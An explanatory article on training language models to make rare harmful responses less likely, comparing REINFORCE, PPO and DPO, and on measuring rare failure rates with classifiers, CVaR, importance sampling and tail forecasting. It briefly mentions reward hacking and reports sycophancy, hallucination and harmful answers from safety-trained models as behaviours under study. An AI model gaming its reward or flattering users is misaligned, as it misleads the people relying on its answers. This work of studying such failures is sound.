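# Choosing which language model responses to penalise: reward-weighted selection compared with DPO and related methods

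## How training makes a response less likely, and why rare failures are hard to reach

A large language model is a neural network that responds to a prompt one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so every possible response has some probability, including those developers do not want users to see. Developers cannot remove a bad response entirely, but they can train the model until that response is so improbable that it hardly ever appears.

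Much of this work happens after the model has learned to predict ordinary text, and the best-known technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps: train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and train a scoring model on them, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

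Some vocabulary comes with this. The language model in training is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives the probability of each possible action. Here the action is a whole response y, and p(y) is the probability that the policy gives it. The scoring model is the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and a response and returns one number r(y), higher for better. Developers also keep a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, the *reference model*, written p_ref. Training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

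average of r(y) over responses drawn from p − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

The subtracted part is the *KL penalty*, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) defines the divergence as the average of log(p(y)/p_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) says the penalty is meant to preserve the reference model's existing knowledge and to limit reward hacking, in which the policy drifts towards text that the reward model scores highly for bad reasons. Lambert notes that many developers who train models to reason on problems with checkable answers now switch the penalty off.

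### Four responses to one prompt

Suppose the policy has only four possible responses to some prompt. A is a good answer, with probability 0.90 and reward +2. B is dull but acceptable, with probability 0.0989 and reward 0. C is bad, with probability 0.001 and reward −4. D is the response the developer most wants to avoid, with probability 0.0001 and reward −8. The mean reward is 0.90 × 2 + 0 − 0.004 − 0.0008, or about 1.795.

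*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard objective measures average performance. D has almost no effect on that mean. Moving all of D's probability to A would raise the mean by 0.001, while moving all of B's would raise it by 0.198, about two hundred times as much.

The objective's optimum makes D much rarer than it is now. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the exact solution in its account of preference training: the best policy is proportional to p_ref(y)·e^(r(y)/β). If the four probabilities above are the reference model's and β is 1, the best policy gives D a probability of about five in a billion, some 20,000 times lower than its current probability. With a very heavy penalty for departing from the reference model, the reduction is much smaller. At β = 10, the best policy would still give D a probability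 of about 37 in a million. With a moderate penalty, D remains a problem because training approaches the optimum slowly.

### What one training step does

The basic algorithm is REINFORCE, from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Leaving the KL penalty aside, it follows this gradient, the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises the average reward fastest:

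average over y drawn from p of (r(y) − b) · ∇ log p(y)

In practice the trainer samples some responses from the policy, scores them, and subtracts a *baseline* b from each score. The update makes responses that score above b more likely and those that score below b less likely, in proportion to the difference. Williams proved that these updates follow the gradient of expected reward on average, for any baseline that does not depend on the sampled response. Probabilities sum to one, so ∇ log p(y), averaged over the policy's samples, is zero, and multiplying it by a constant leaves it at zero. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't change the average update and only makes the updates less noisy. A common choice today is the leave-one-out baseline, which for each response is the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt.

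What "less likely" means for everything else depends on the softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores (*logits*, written z) into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, works through its gradient:

∂ log p(i) / ∂z(j) = 1 − p(i) when j is i itself, and −p(j) for any other j

To penalise response i, training moves against this gradient. The logit of response i falls by 1 − p(i), and every other response's logit rises by that response's current probability, so the changes sum to zero. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) derives the same rule for single tokens and concludes that, when a token is penalised, the most likely alternative gains the most.

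Applying this update to D, the dangerous response, with a step of size 1 lowers D's logit by 0.9999 and raises A's by 0.90, B's by 0.0989 and C's by 0.001. After the softmax, D's probability has dropped from 0.0001 to about 0.000016, as the developer wanted, and A's has risen to 0.953. But the probability of B, a harmless response, has fallen from 0.0989 to 0.047, because A's logit rose far more than B's and the softmax divides by the new total. Since probabilities sum to one, lowering one response's probability must raise the combined probability of the others, but it can still lower some of them individually.

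(The example gives each whole response its own logit. A real model applies the softmax token by token and computes all of its logits from shared parameters, so a push on one response also moves responses that resemble it. The softmax rule describes the change that an update aims at, before that sharing has its effect.)

### The smallest push goes to the worst response

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not single out D. It combines the pushes from all four responses, each weighted by how often the policy gives it and by how far its reward lies from the mean. Most of the terms cancel, and what remains is a formula that Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use as the starting point of their analysis:

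change in z(y) = step size × p(y) · (r(y) − mean reward)

With a step size of 1, and with the policy still equal to the reference model (so that the KL penalty contributes nothing yet), the step looks like this:

| Response | Probability | Reward | Reward − mean | Change in logit | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | +2 | +0.205 | +0.184 | 0.928 |
| B | 0.0989 | 0 | −1.795 | −0.178 | 0.0710 |
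| C | 0.001 | −4 | −5.795 | −0.0058 | 0.00085 |
| D | 0.0001 | −8 | −9.795 | −0.00098 | 0.000086 |

D has by far the worst reward but gets the smallest downward push, because the formula multiplies its large shortfall by a tiny probability. D gets roughly 0.5% of the total downward push, while about 96% goes to B, whose only fault is being less good than A.

D's probability falls by 14% in this step, almost entirely because A's probability rises, which lowers the probability of every other response. The change to D's own logit, −0.00098, would lower D's probability by only 0.1% on its own. A can only keep rising while the other responses have probability left to lose.

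Suppose B's and C's probability moves to A, so that A has probability 0.9999 and D still has 0.0001. The mean reward is now 1.999. One step raises A's logit by 0.001 and lowers D's by 0.001, which makes D 0.2% less likely, compared with 14% before. At this step size, D's probability takes about 500 steps to halve, about 4,500 to fall tenfold, and about 49,500 to fall a hundredfold. Each further tenfold reduction takes ten times as many steps as the one before, because the updates that lower D's probability shrink as that probability falls.

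Mei and colleagues proved that this slowness is general, at least for policies that give each action its own logit, as the example does. The gap between the policy's average reward and the best possible one shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps. They also proved a matching lower bound, so a better analysis of the same update cannot give a faster rate. Their result assumes the exact gradient at every step, whereas real training has only an approximation.

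### What sampling adds

A trainer cannot average over all possible responses, so it samples a few. Suppose it draws eight per prompt and uses the leave-one-out baseline. When the policy gives A with probability 0.9999, all eight samples will be A in about 1,249 batches out of 1,250. Every reward then equals its baseline, so the reward part of the update is zero for this prompt. In the remaining batch, D appears and scores 10 points below its baseline, and the update lowers its probability sharply. The smooth decline worked out above is an average over many zero updates and a few large ones.

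Standard methods directly lower the probability of a bad response only when the policy produces it, so these direct corrections become rarer as training succeeds. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) build their case on this problem in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*. Even when a bad response has become as rare as one in a million, a service that answers billions of queries will deliver it thousands of times.

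A theorem in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) supports a similar conclusion without treating responses as separate entries in a table. For any one prompt, the size of the expected gradient is at most a constant times the standard deviation of the reward raised to the power 2/3, where the constant depends on the network and the length of the response. If nearly all of the policy's responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the policy learns almost nothing from that prompt. In the example, the standard deviation drops from 0.63 at the start to 0.10 once only A and D remain. Razin and colleagues studied the opposite case, prompts where the model's responses are about equally poor, and found many of them in three of the seven datasets of a text-generation benchmark, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. But the bound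 holds whatever the average reward is, so it also applies to a policy whose responses are nearly always good.

A prompt whose rewards vary little still contributes little to training under proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or with Adam. PPO, a widely used relative of REINFORCE that limits how far each update can move the policy, has a similar bound on its gradient. Adam, the standard optimiser, rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so the prompt's contribution stays just as small relative to the others.

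However, training may make rare insults less likely even if the policy never produces them, because lowering the probability of a common insult can also lower that of rarer ones when the network shares parameters between responses. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that such indirect reductions occur, and a toy experiment in their paper offers some evidence of how large they are. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. Responses were at most two tokens long, so they could calculate the total probability of a response containing a word from a hand-picked list, mostly swear words, instead of estimating it from samples. REINFORCE and PPO both cut that probability quickly at the start of training and then made little further progress. Another method pushed it much lower, although average reward was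 nearly identical for all three. DistilGPT2 shares parameters between responses, but generalisation was not enough to give REINFORCE and PPO the same reduction. With only one prompt and two-token responses, the experiment cannot settle how much a large model transfers from common failures to rare ones.

### Which responses to penalise, and how hard

If the policy takes too long to produce D, the developer has to introduce D, or a similar response, into training another way and deliberately lower its probability. This requires deciding which responses to penalise and how strongly.

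Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes the responses it penalises from a fixed set of pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. It widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, relative to the reference model. Zhao and colleagues' method, RePULSe, trains a second model to find low-reward responses that the policy could still give, and lowers the policy's probability of giving them.

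Either decision can lead to two opposite errors. Training can miss a rare failure, because D was never in the set of penalised responses or because the push on it was too weak. It can also suppress good or acceptable responses, as the direct push on D did to B. Pushing harder makes the first error less likely and the second more likely. If the penalised set does not contain D or anything close to it, a harder push may suppress B without making D less likely.

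## Defining an undesired output and measuring how often it occurs

Before training a model to avoid failures, a developer has to decide which responses count as failures, and this choice can change the measured failure rate by a large factor. In the four-response example, if failures are responses with a reward below −5, only D counts and the failure rate is 1 in 10,000. Raising the threshold to −3 adds C, which increases the rate to 11 in 10,000 for the same policy.

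### Reward thresholds, word lists and harm classifiers

A team that already has a reward model can count a response as a failure if its reward r(y) is below a threshold η. Zhao and colleagues did this in their two larger experiments. One used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, a very small chat model, as the policy. Nearly all rewards lay between −5 and 5, and they set η to −5. The other used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Rewards usually ran from about −10 to 10, and they set η to −7. They chose these thresholds by reading samples and looking for a level below which most responses were egregiously bad.

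They acknowledge that such conservative thresholds miss some undesirable responses. A higher threshold would have included nonsense and irrelevant text, which their reward models also score low, though usually not below the thresholds they chose. The failure rate would then have partly measured incoherence, and a training method could have improved it by making the policy more fluent without making it less harmful. No threshold can catch a harmful response that the reward model scores well.

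A word list, like the one in Zhao and colleagues' two-token experiment, is cruder but exact. It misses harm expressed in polite words and catches innocent uses of the listed ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how readily Claude models give instructions for making dangerous substances, and one of their measures also missed harmful outputs. It was the probability of one fixed sentence, which took the least compute because it needs only a single pass through the model, but it did not count the same instructions in a different word order. They also checked whether a sampled response contained a keyword for the substance. That catches the reordered sentence, but it would also catch a safety warning that contains the keyword.

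A harm classifier, often a language model acting as a judge, reads the prompt and the response together, so it can distinguish a warning from instructions. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses the classifier from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests. The classifier scores a response from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.25, by how much it would help a malicious user, and the paper counts a score of 0.75 or more as a failure. In one of the paper's examples, a response that opens with a legal warning and then lists steps for making a fake passport scored 0.75.

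The trouble with classifiers is that a small error rate can be much larger than the failure rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, use this relation:

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × true failure rate

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of failures that the classifier flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of failures and 1% of acceptable responses, and the true failure rate is 1 in 10,000. It will flag 1.009% of all responses, and fewer than 1% of those will be failures.

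In principle a developer can solve the equation for the true rate. Feng and colleagues estimate the two error rates from a small set of responses that people have labelled, as does *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). This works when failures are common, as in Feng and colleagues' main illustration, which tests whether a failure rate is below 25%, but not when they are rare. Even with 10,000 acceptable responses labelled by hand, the estimate of a 1% false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, which is ten times the failure rate in the example, so somebody has to read the flagged responses.

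Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues (2026) report in *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* that automatic evaluators at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, flagged 140,000 failures in six months. A second language model could not corroborate 94% of them. A vendor's upgrade to the judge model once cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, with no real change in the product.

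The team tightened its definitions. Many evaluators now flag a response only if the judge fails it on every one of several runs, and many of the instructions reserve a fail for clear or pervasive faults. On a benchmark of 2,482 cases, 24 of 4,002 flags were real failures before the change, and 43 of 88 were afterwards. The stricter evaluators still caught all 570 severe synthetic failures, but the team had deliberately made those unambiguous, so the result is weak evidence about borderline cases. Zhao and colleagues made much the same trade with their thresholds, accepting some missed failures so that most of the ones they counted were real.

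### Failure rate, average return and CVaR

For one prompt, the failure rate is the total probability the policy assigns to responses that count as failures. For a set of prompts, it is the average of those rates, so it depends on which prompts are in the set. Adding adversarial prompts to a test set will usually raise it, even though the policy hasn't changed.

A policy can get a failure rate near zero by giving every user the same bland refusal, so Zhao and colleagues plot the failure rate against the average return, which is the average reward minus the KL penalty. One method is clearly better than another only if it has a lower failure rate at the same return, or a higher return at the same failure rate.

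Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids the threshold. It is the mean reward of the worst fraction of responses, and the developer chooses the fraction. (Some methods also train on it directly.) To find it for the worst 1% in the example, start from the lowest reward and work upwards until the probabilities add up to 0.01. This takes in all of D, all of C, and 0.0089 of B:

CVaR = (0.0001 × −8 + 0.001 × −4 + 0.0089 × 0) / 0.01 = −0.48

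For the worst 0.1% the same calculation gives −4.4, and for the worst 0.01% it gives −8, because that fraction contains only D. Moving all of D's probability to A would improve the three figures to −0.40, −4.0 and −4.0 but would hardly change the average reward. CVaR is therefore far more sensitive to a rare failure than the average is, provided the fraction is small enough.

Unlike the failure rate, CVaR also reflects how bad the failures are. But it is calculated directly from the reward model's scores, so if the reward model gives gibberish −9 and a dangerous answer −8, CVaR will count the gibberish as worse. A very small fraction also leaves very little data, since the worst 0.01% of 10,000 samples is a single response.

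### How many samples a rare failure needs

If the failure rate is p, the chance that n independent samples contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n. A developer who draws 10,000 responses and finds no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000.

At a million queries a day, a failure rate of 0.03% would still allow 300 failures a day. A rate of one in a million would give one a day on average, and confirming that the rate is no higher would take about three million samples without a failure.

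Comparing two training methods also takes a lot of data. Suppose one method leaves a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and the other leaves a rate of 1 in 20,000. A developer would need about 470,000 samples from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

Zhao and colleagues' evaluations were smaller than this. In the Llama experiment, they drew four responses to each of 2,500 held-out prompts, or 10,000 per trained model, and averaged over five training runs. Even if none of the five models had produced a failure, the pooled 50,000 samples would only have bounded the failure rate at about 6 in 100,000, which is 60 times the one-in-a-million rate that motivates their paper. Their experiments can compare methods on fairly common failures, but applying the ranking to much rarer ones is an extrapolation.

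The 3/n rule also assumes that the samples represent the queries users will send. Ten thousand responses to a single prompt can be enough to estimate the failure rate precisely for that prompt, but not for other prompts.

### Harmful answers from safety-trained models

Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful StrongREJECT prompts from each of five safety-trained models, more than 15 million responses in all. The prompts were plain requests without jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get around safety training. For comparison, the researchers also took one response per prompt by greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at every step.

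| Model | Prompts with a harmful greedy answer | Prompts with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The increase is between 6-fold and 60-fold. The ranking of the models also depends on the number of samples, which a benchmark that takes one response per prompt cannot show. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after about 1,000 samples per prompt.

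The right-hand column is very sensitive to classifier errors, though. If the classifier wrongly flagged just 2 in every 100,000 harmless responses, about 18% of prompts would have at least one flag in 10,000 samples, even if the model never gave a harmful answer. That is as high as the figure for Olmo-3-7B. A false positive rate of about 13 in 100,000, which is still low for a classifier, would account for Llama-3.1-8B's 74%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make errors. Their evidence is strongest for prompts where the classifier flagged dozens or hundreds of responses, since a false positive rate this low could not produce so many.

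### Estimating a rare failure rate with importance sampling

Drawing ten thousand samples per prompt takes too much compute for routine testing, and is still too few to measure rates much below 1 in 10,000. The main contribution of Angell and colleagues is to estimate these rates with less compute by using *importance sampling*. They sample from a second model that fails more often, then correct for the difference between the two models.

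Write h(y) = 1 if the response y is a failure and 0 otherwise, and q(y) for the probability that the second model gives y. The policy's failure rate is the sum of p(y)·h(y) over all responses. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(y) leaves the sum unchanged:

failure rate = Σ p(y)·h(y) = Σ q(y) · [p(y)/q(y)] · h(y)

The right-hand side is an average over responses drawn from q. The ratio w(y) = p(y)/q(y) is the *importance weight*, which is small for a response that the second model gives much more often than the policy does. With k draws from the second model, the estimate is

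(1/k) × the sum of w(y)·h(y) over the k draws

Suppose a developer draws 500 responses from the second model, and 100 of them are failures with an average weight of 0.0005. The weights of the failures add up to 0.05 and the other 400 responses add nothing, so the policy's estimated failure rate is 0.05/500 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If the developer had drawn 500 responses from the policy itself, there would have been a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

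The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every failure that the policy can. Its accuracy depends on how even the weights are. If all 100 failures had the same weight, the standard error would be about 9% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses to be as precise. But if one more of the 500 responses were a failure with a weight of 0.05, it would double the estimate. A response's weight is a product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the two models can make the weights of long responses very uneven.

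The ideal second model would produce only failures, each in proportion to its probability under the policy. Every weight would then equal the failure rate, so one draw would be enough. Building this model requires already knowing the failure rate, so Angell and colleagues approximate the model instead. They modify a copy of the policy to give harmful answers more often, keep it close to the original so that the weights stay manageable, and use a tenth of the prompts to find the version that gives the least noisy estimates. This method requires access to the policy's parameters.

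With 500 to 1,000 draws per prompt, the method's estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples, so it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also worked for two milder failures, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts), each tested on 20 harmless but leading prompts. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

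Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with direct sampling only for prompts where 10,000 direct samples contained at least one failure, so their lowest estimates, one of which is 5 in a trillion, were not checked. These estimates depend on the second model producing the right kinds of failure in the right proportions. If it rarely produces one kind that the policy can produce, the estimate will usually be too low, and the error can't be detected from the samples.

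Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, later compared the method with their own, weighted ensemble sampling, which draws only from the policy. It pauses partway through generating a batch of responses, copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate stays correct on average. On three categories of harmful prompt, with Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 samples, the importance sampling estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, and the weighted ensemble estimates by 14%, 16% and 26%.

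This is weaker evidence against importance sampling than it looks. In these runs the second model gave harmful answers in only 0.4% to 2.3% of draws, which was less often than the unmodified policy in two of the three categories and about 1.6 times as often in the third. A second model that gives harmful answers hardly more often than the first cannot save many samples. The comparison does show that the method can go wrong with a poor second model, and that a developer should check how often that model gives harmful answers before trusting the estimate.

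Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the definition of failure changes. They used importance sampling, with samples from a second model, to estimate how often a small story-writing model produces text above a certain toxicity score, and the estimate was within 3% of the reference value. When they reused the same samples with three successively lower cutoffs, the estimates were too low by 20%, 36% and 58%, because the second model had specialised in the most toxic stories. A developer who changes the threshold therefore also needs a new second model.

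In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri estimate how often a policy fails by blending it with a less safe variant in different proportions. They measure the failure rate of the blends where failures are common, then extend the trend to the unblended policy. Using Qwen 3 4B, they took prompts that had produced no harmful answer in 100 samples and tried to predict which would produce one in 100,000. Their method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it outperformed importance sampling. However, the trend is only an empirical finding, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere. The test also only required sorting prompts into two groups, which is easier than estimating each prompt's failure rate.

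### Rewording a prompt, and prompts nobody has tested

All of these methods estimate the failure rate for a given prompt, and that rate can change enormously when the prompt is reworded. Angell and colleagues used the language model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 prompts. Phi-4's estimated failure rate was about 1 in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for one of its rewordings. That rewording alone brings the average over all 26 wordings to at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original.

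Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates will exaggerate the effect, so direct sampling gives more convincing evidence. Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 100 original prompts and to the worst rewording of each. The share of prompts with at least one harmful answer rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer who measures the failure rate before and after training should therefore use many wordings of each request. Otherwise training may appear to have removed a failure when it has only removed it for the wording in the test set.

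No test set contains every query that users will send, so the last step is to forecast failures on new queries. Angell and colleagues use a simple calculation. If 1% of test prompts have a failure rate above 0.1, 100 new prompts from the same source will include at least one such prompt with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Their forecasts were accurate when they estimated the failure rates of 30% of the reworded prompts and predicted those of the other 70%. But they split the prompts randomly, so most of the "unseen" prompts were rewordings of requests also in the first group. A forecast made directly from the observed rates also assigns zero probability to a prompt with a higher failure rate than any tested.

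Jones and colleagues had already proposed a way to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in a set much larger than the one tested. They convert each test prompt's failure probability p to the score −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities. They plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high, then fit a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for, say, the worst prompt in 100,000 from a test of 1,000. For requests about dangerous substances, forecasts of the worst of 90,000 prompts from 900 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes for these requests, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time.

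They tested only up to a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and always took test and deployment prompts from the same source. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, and counted a response as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

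They give two reasons why this can happen. The highest scores may curve upwards instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that turns up in deployment. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse, a test set of a million will probably contain no such prompts, while ten billion deployment queries will contain about a hundred. Forecasts based on common prompts can't predict how the model will respond to these rare ones if its behaviour on the two is only weakly related.

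## Choosing rejected responses for DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) penalises the rejected responses in a dataset of response pairs, so the developer decides what to penalise before training starts. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to reach the goal of RLHF. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training.

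### From preferences to a loss

The derivation starts from the best policy under the KL-penalised objective. Write p* for this policy and Z for the constant that makes its probabilities sum to one:

p*(y) = p_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p_ref(y)) + β log Z

The best policy therefore determines the reward of every response, up to the constant β log Z. Z is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can calculate it for a real model.

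The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options, gets rid of it. Under this model, the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, people would prefer each with probability ½. In the four-response example, A has reward +2 and C has −4, so people would prefer A to C with probability σ(6), or 99.75%. When we substitute the expression for the reward into this formula, the two β log Z terms cancel.

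Only probabilities under p* and the reference model remain. DPO puts the policy in training, p, in place of p* and fits it to the recorded preferences by maximum likelihood. For a pair with chosen response y_w and rejected response y_l, the loss is

loss = −log σ(m), where m = β · [log(p(y_w)/p_ref(y_w)) − log(p(y_l)/p_ref(y_l))]

The margin m measures how much training has raised the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. When training starts, the policy equals the reference model, so m is zero and every pair has a loss of log 2, whether its rejected response is dangerous or only dull. The loss does not include a reward model's scores, even if those scores were used to decide which response to reject.

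Rafailov and colleagues also give the gradient of the loss for one pair:

−β · σ(−m) · [∇ log p(y_w) − ∇ log p(y_l)]

A training step moves against this gradient, which pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. The factor σ(−m) scales the push. It starts at ½, rises towards 1 if the policy comes to rank the pair the wrong way round, and falls towards 0 as the pair becomes well separated in the right order. Rafailov and colleagues found that leaving out this factor could make the model degenerate.

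The push fades sooner when β is larger. The factor drops from ½ to 0.1 when m reaches log 9, about 2.2. To reach that point, training must multiply the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one by 9 if β = 1, but by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, if β = 0.1. At values of β near 0.1, which are common in practice, DPO therefore keeps pushing long after the rejected response has become very rare.

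### One step on the pair (A, C)

If A is the chosen response and C the rejected one, with β = 0.1, a step size of 1 and the policy still equal to the reference model, the size of the push is 0.1 × ½ = 0.05. By the softmax rule, raising log p(A) would lower the logits of B and D by 0.05 times each response's probability, but lowering log p(C) would raise them by the same amounts, so these effects cancel. A's logit rises by 0.05, C's falls by 0.05, and those of B and D do not change.

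| Response | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (chosen) | +0.05 | 0.90 | 0.9045 |
| B | 0 | 0.0989 | 0.0945 |
| C (rejected) | −0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00091 |
| D | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.000096 |

C gets as large a push as A, although it is 900 times rarer. In the reinforcement learning step on the same four responses, the push on C was only 3% as large as the push on A, because that update multiplies each response's shortfall by its probability. DPO's gradient doesn't include this probability factor. If the pair were (A, D), D's logit would also fall by 0.05, and a hundred such steps would make D about 2,500 times less likely. DPO can therefore push down a rare failure quickly if the failure is in the dataset.

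If it isn't, the result is much worse. After a hundred steps on (A, C), C is about 2,500 times less likely, while B and D are each about 47 times less likely. B and D fall only because A takes a growing share of the total probability. The harmless B falls as much as the dangerous D because the data don't distinguish them.

Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, prove a more general version of this. If a policy minimises the DPO loss, so does any other policy that gives the responses in the dataset the same relative probabilities, whatever probabilities it gives to other responses. A policy that gives D a probability of one in a billion can therefore have the same loss as one that gives it one in ten. Pan and colleagues, discussed next, have a related theorem on responses absent from the data.

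In a real network, lowering the probability of C may also lower that of D if the two responses are similar. Kim and colleagues tested this kind of spillover by taking one gradient step on a single pair. The chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely. An unrelated response hardly changed, but one similar in meaning to the chosen response became noticeably more likely. When they used a whole batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. A developer who rejects C in the hope of suppressing D is relying on a similar spillover from the rejected response, which the loss does not guarantee.

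### How often a response is chosen and how often it is rejected

In a large dataset, similar responses turn up on both sides: a cautious answer may be the chosen one in some pairs and the rejected one in others. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, work out what DPO converges to in that case. Write w(y) for the probability that a randomly drawn chosen response is y, and l(y) for the same probability among rejected responses. If the data contain chosen and rejected responses drawn independently of each other, the policy that minimises the loss satisfies

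p(y) ∝ p_ref(y) · (w(y)/l(y))^(1/β)

To see why, consider two responses, y and y′. If the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently, pairs in which y beats y′ occur with frequency w(y)·l(y′), and pairs in which y′ beats y occur with frequency w(y′)·l(y). The loss is smallest when σ(m) equals the share of these pairs that y wins, so the margin m equals log(w(y)/l(y)) − log(w(y′)/l(y′)). Dividing by β and adding back the reference model's log-probabilities gives the formula. This argument does not assume that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

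The exponent amplifies small imbalances between the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose a response is half as common among the chosen responses as among the rejected ones. At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so DPO's optimum multiplies the response's reference probability by (½)¹⁰, a cut of about 1,000-fold relative to a response equally common in both sets. At β = 1 the cut would be only twofold. If training reached the optimum, a modest excess of cautious answers among the rejected responses could therefore nearly eliminate cautious answers from the model's output.

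The formula assumes that chosen and rejected responses are drawn independently, which is not the case when an annotator compares two responses, because choosing one means rejecting the other. In an extreme case, the dataset contains only two responses, always paired with each other, and y wins a third of the time. The loss is smallest when the policy has cut y's odds by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. The formula assigns y a ratio of ½ and its rival a ratio of 2, so it predicts a cut by a factor of 4¹⁰, or about a million. It is a good guide to the direction of the effect and to the role of β, but it can get the size badly wrong in datasets where the same few responses are repeatedly paired.

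Pan and colleagues use the formula to argue that chosen responses matter more than rejected ones. With β = 1 and rejected responses sampled from the reference model, the optimum is the distribution of chosen responses, so the policy cannot be better than those responses. If two sets of rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are very rare, w(y)/l(y) is close to zero there for both sets, so the resulting policies are nearly the same.

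That argument holds only if both datasets contain the bad responses. If one dataset rejects a bad response D in 1% of pairs and another rejects it in 0.01%, and neither chooses it, D's optimal probability is zero under both. If the second dataset never contains D, the ratio becomes 0/0 and the loss does not determine D's probability. Whether a rare failure appears among the rejected responses therefore matters far more than how often it appears there.

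### A fixed dataset or samples from the policy

Rafailov and colleagues propose sampling two responses per prompt from the reference model, asking people which is better, and training on those preferences. They expect many developers to reuse public datasets instead, which contain other models' responses. They suggest that these developers first fine-tune their model on the chosen responses and use the fine-tuned model as the reference, so that the data look more like the reference model's own output.

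Training on a public dataset may largely penalise failures that the policy would never produce. Sampling rejected responses from the policy avoids this, and resampling as the policy changes keeps the dataset relevant. Kim and colleagues recommend resampling because each round can add responses that the old dataset lacked.

Sampling rejected responses from the current policy is not enough to single out bad ones. Pan and colleagues analyse a version of DPO that samples rejected responses this way and keeps the chosen responses fixed. When β is small, σ(−m) stays close to ½ for most pairs, so the rejected responses are all weighted about equally. Because the average of ∇ log p(y) over the policy's own samples is zero, the updates that lower their probabilities nearly cancel. The procedure then reduces to supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses plus a KL penalty.

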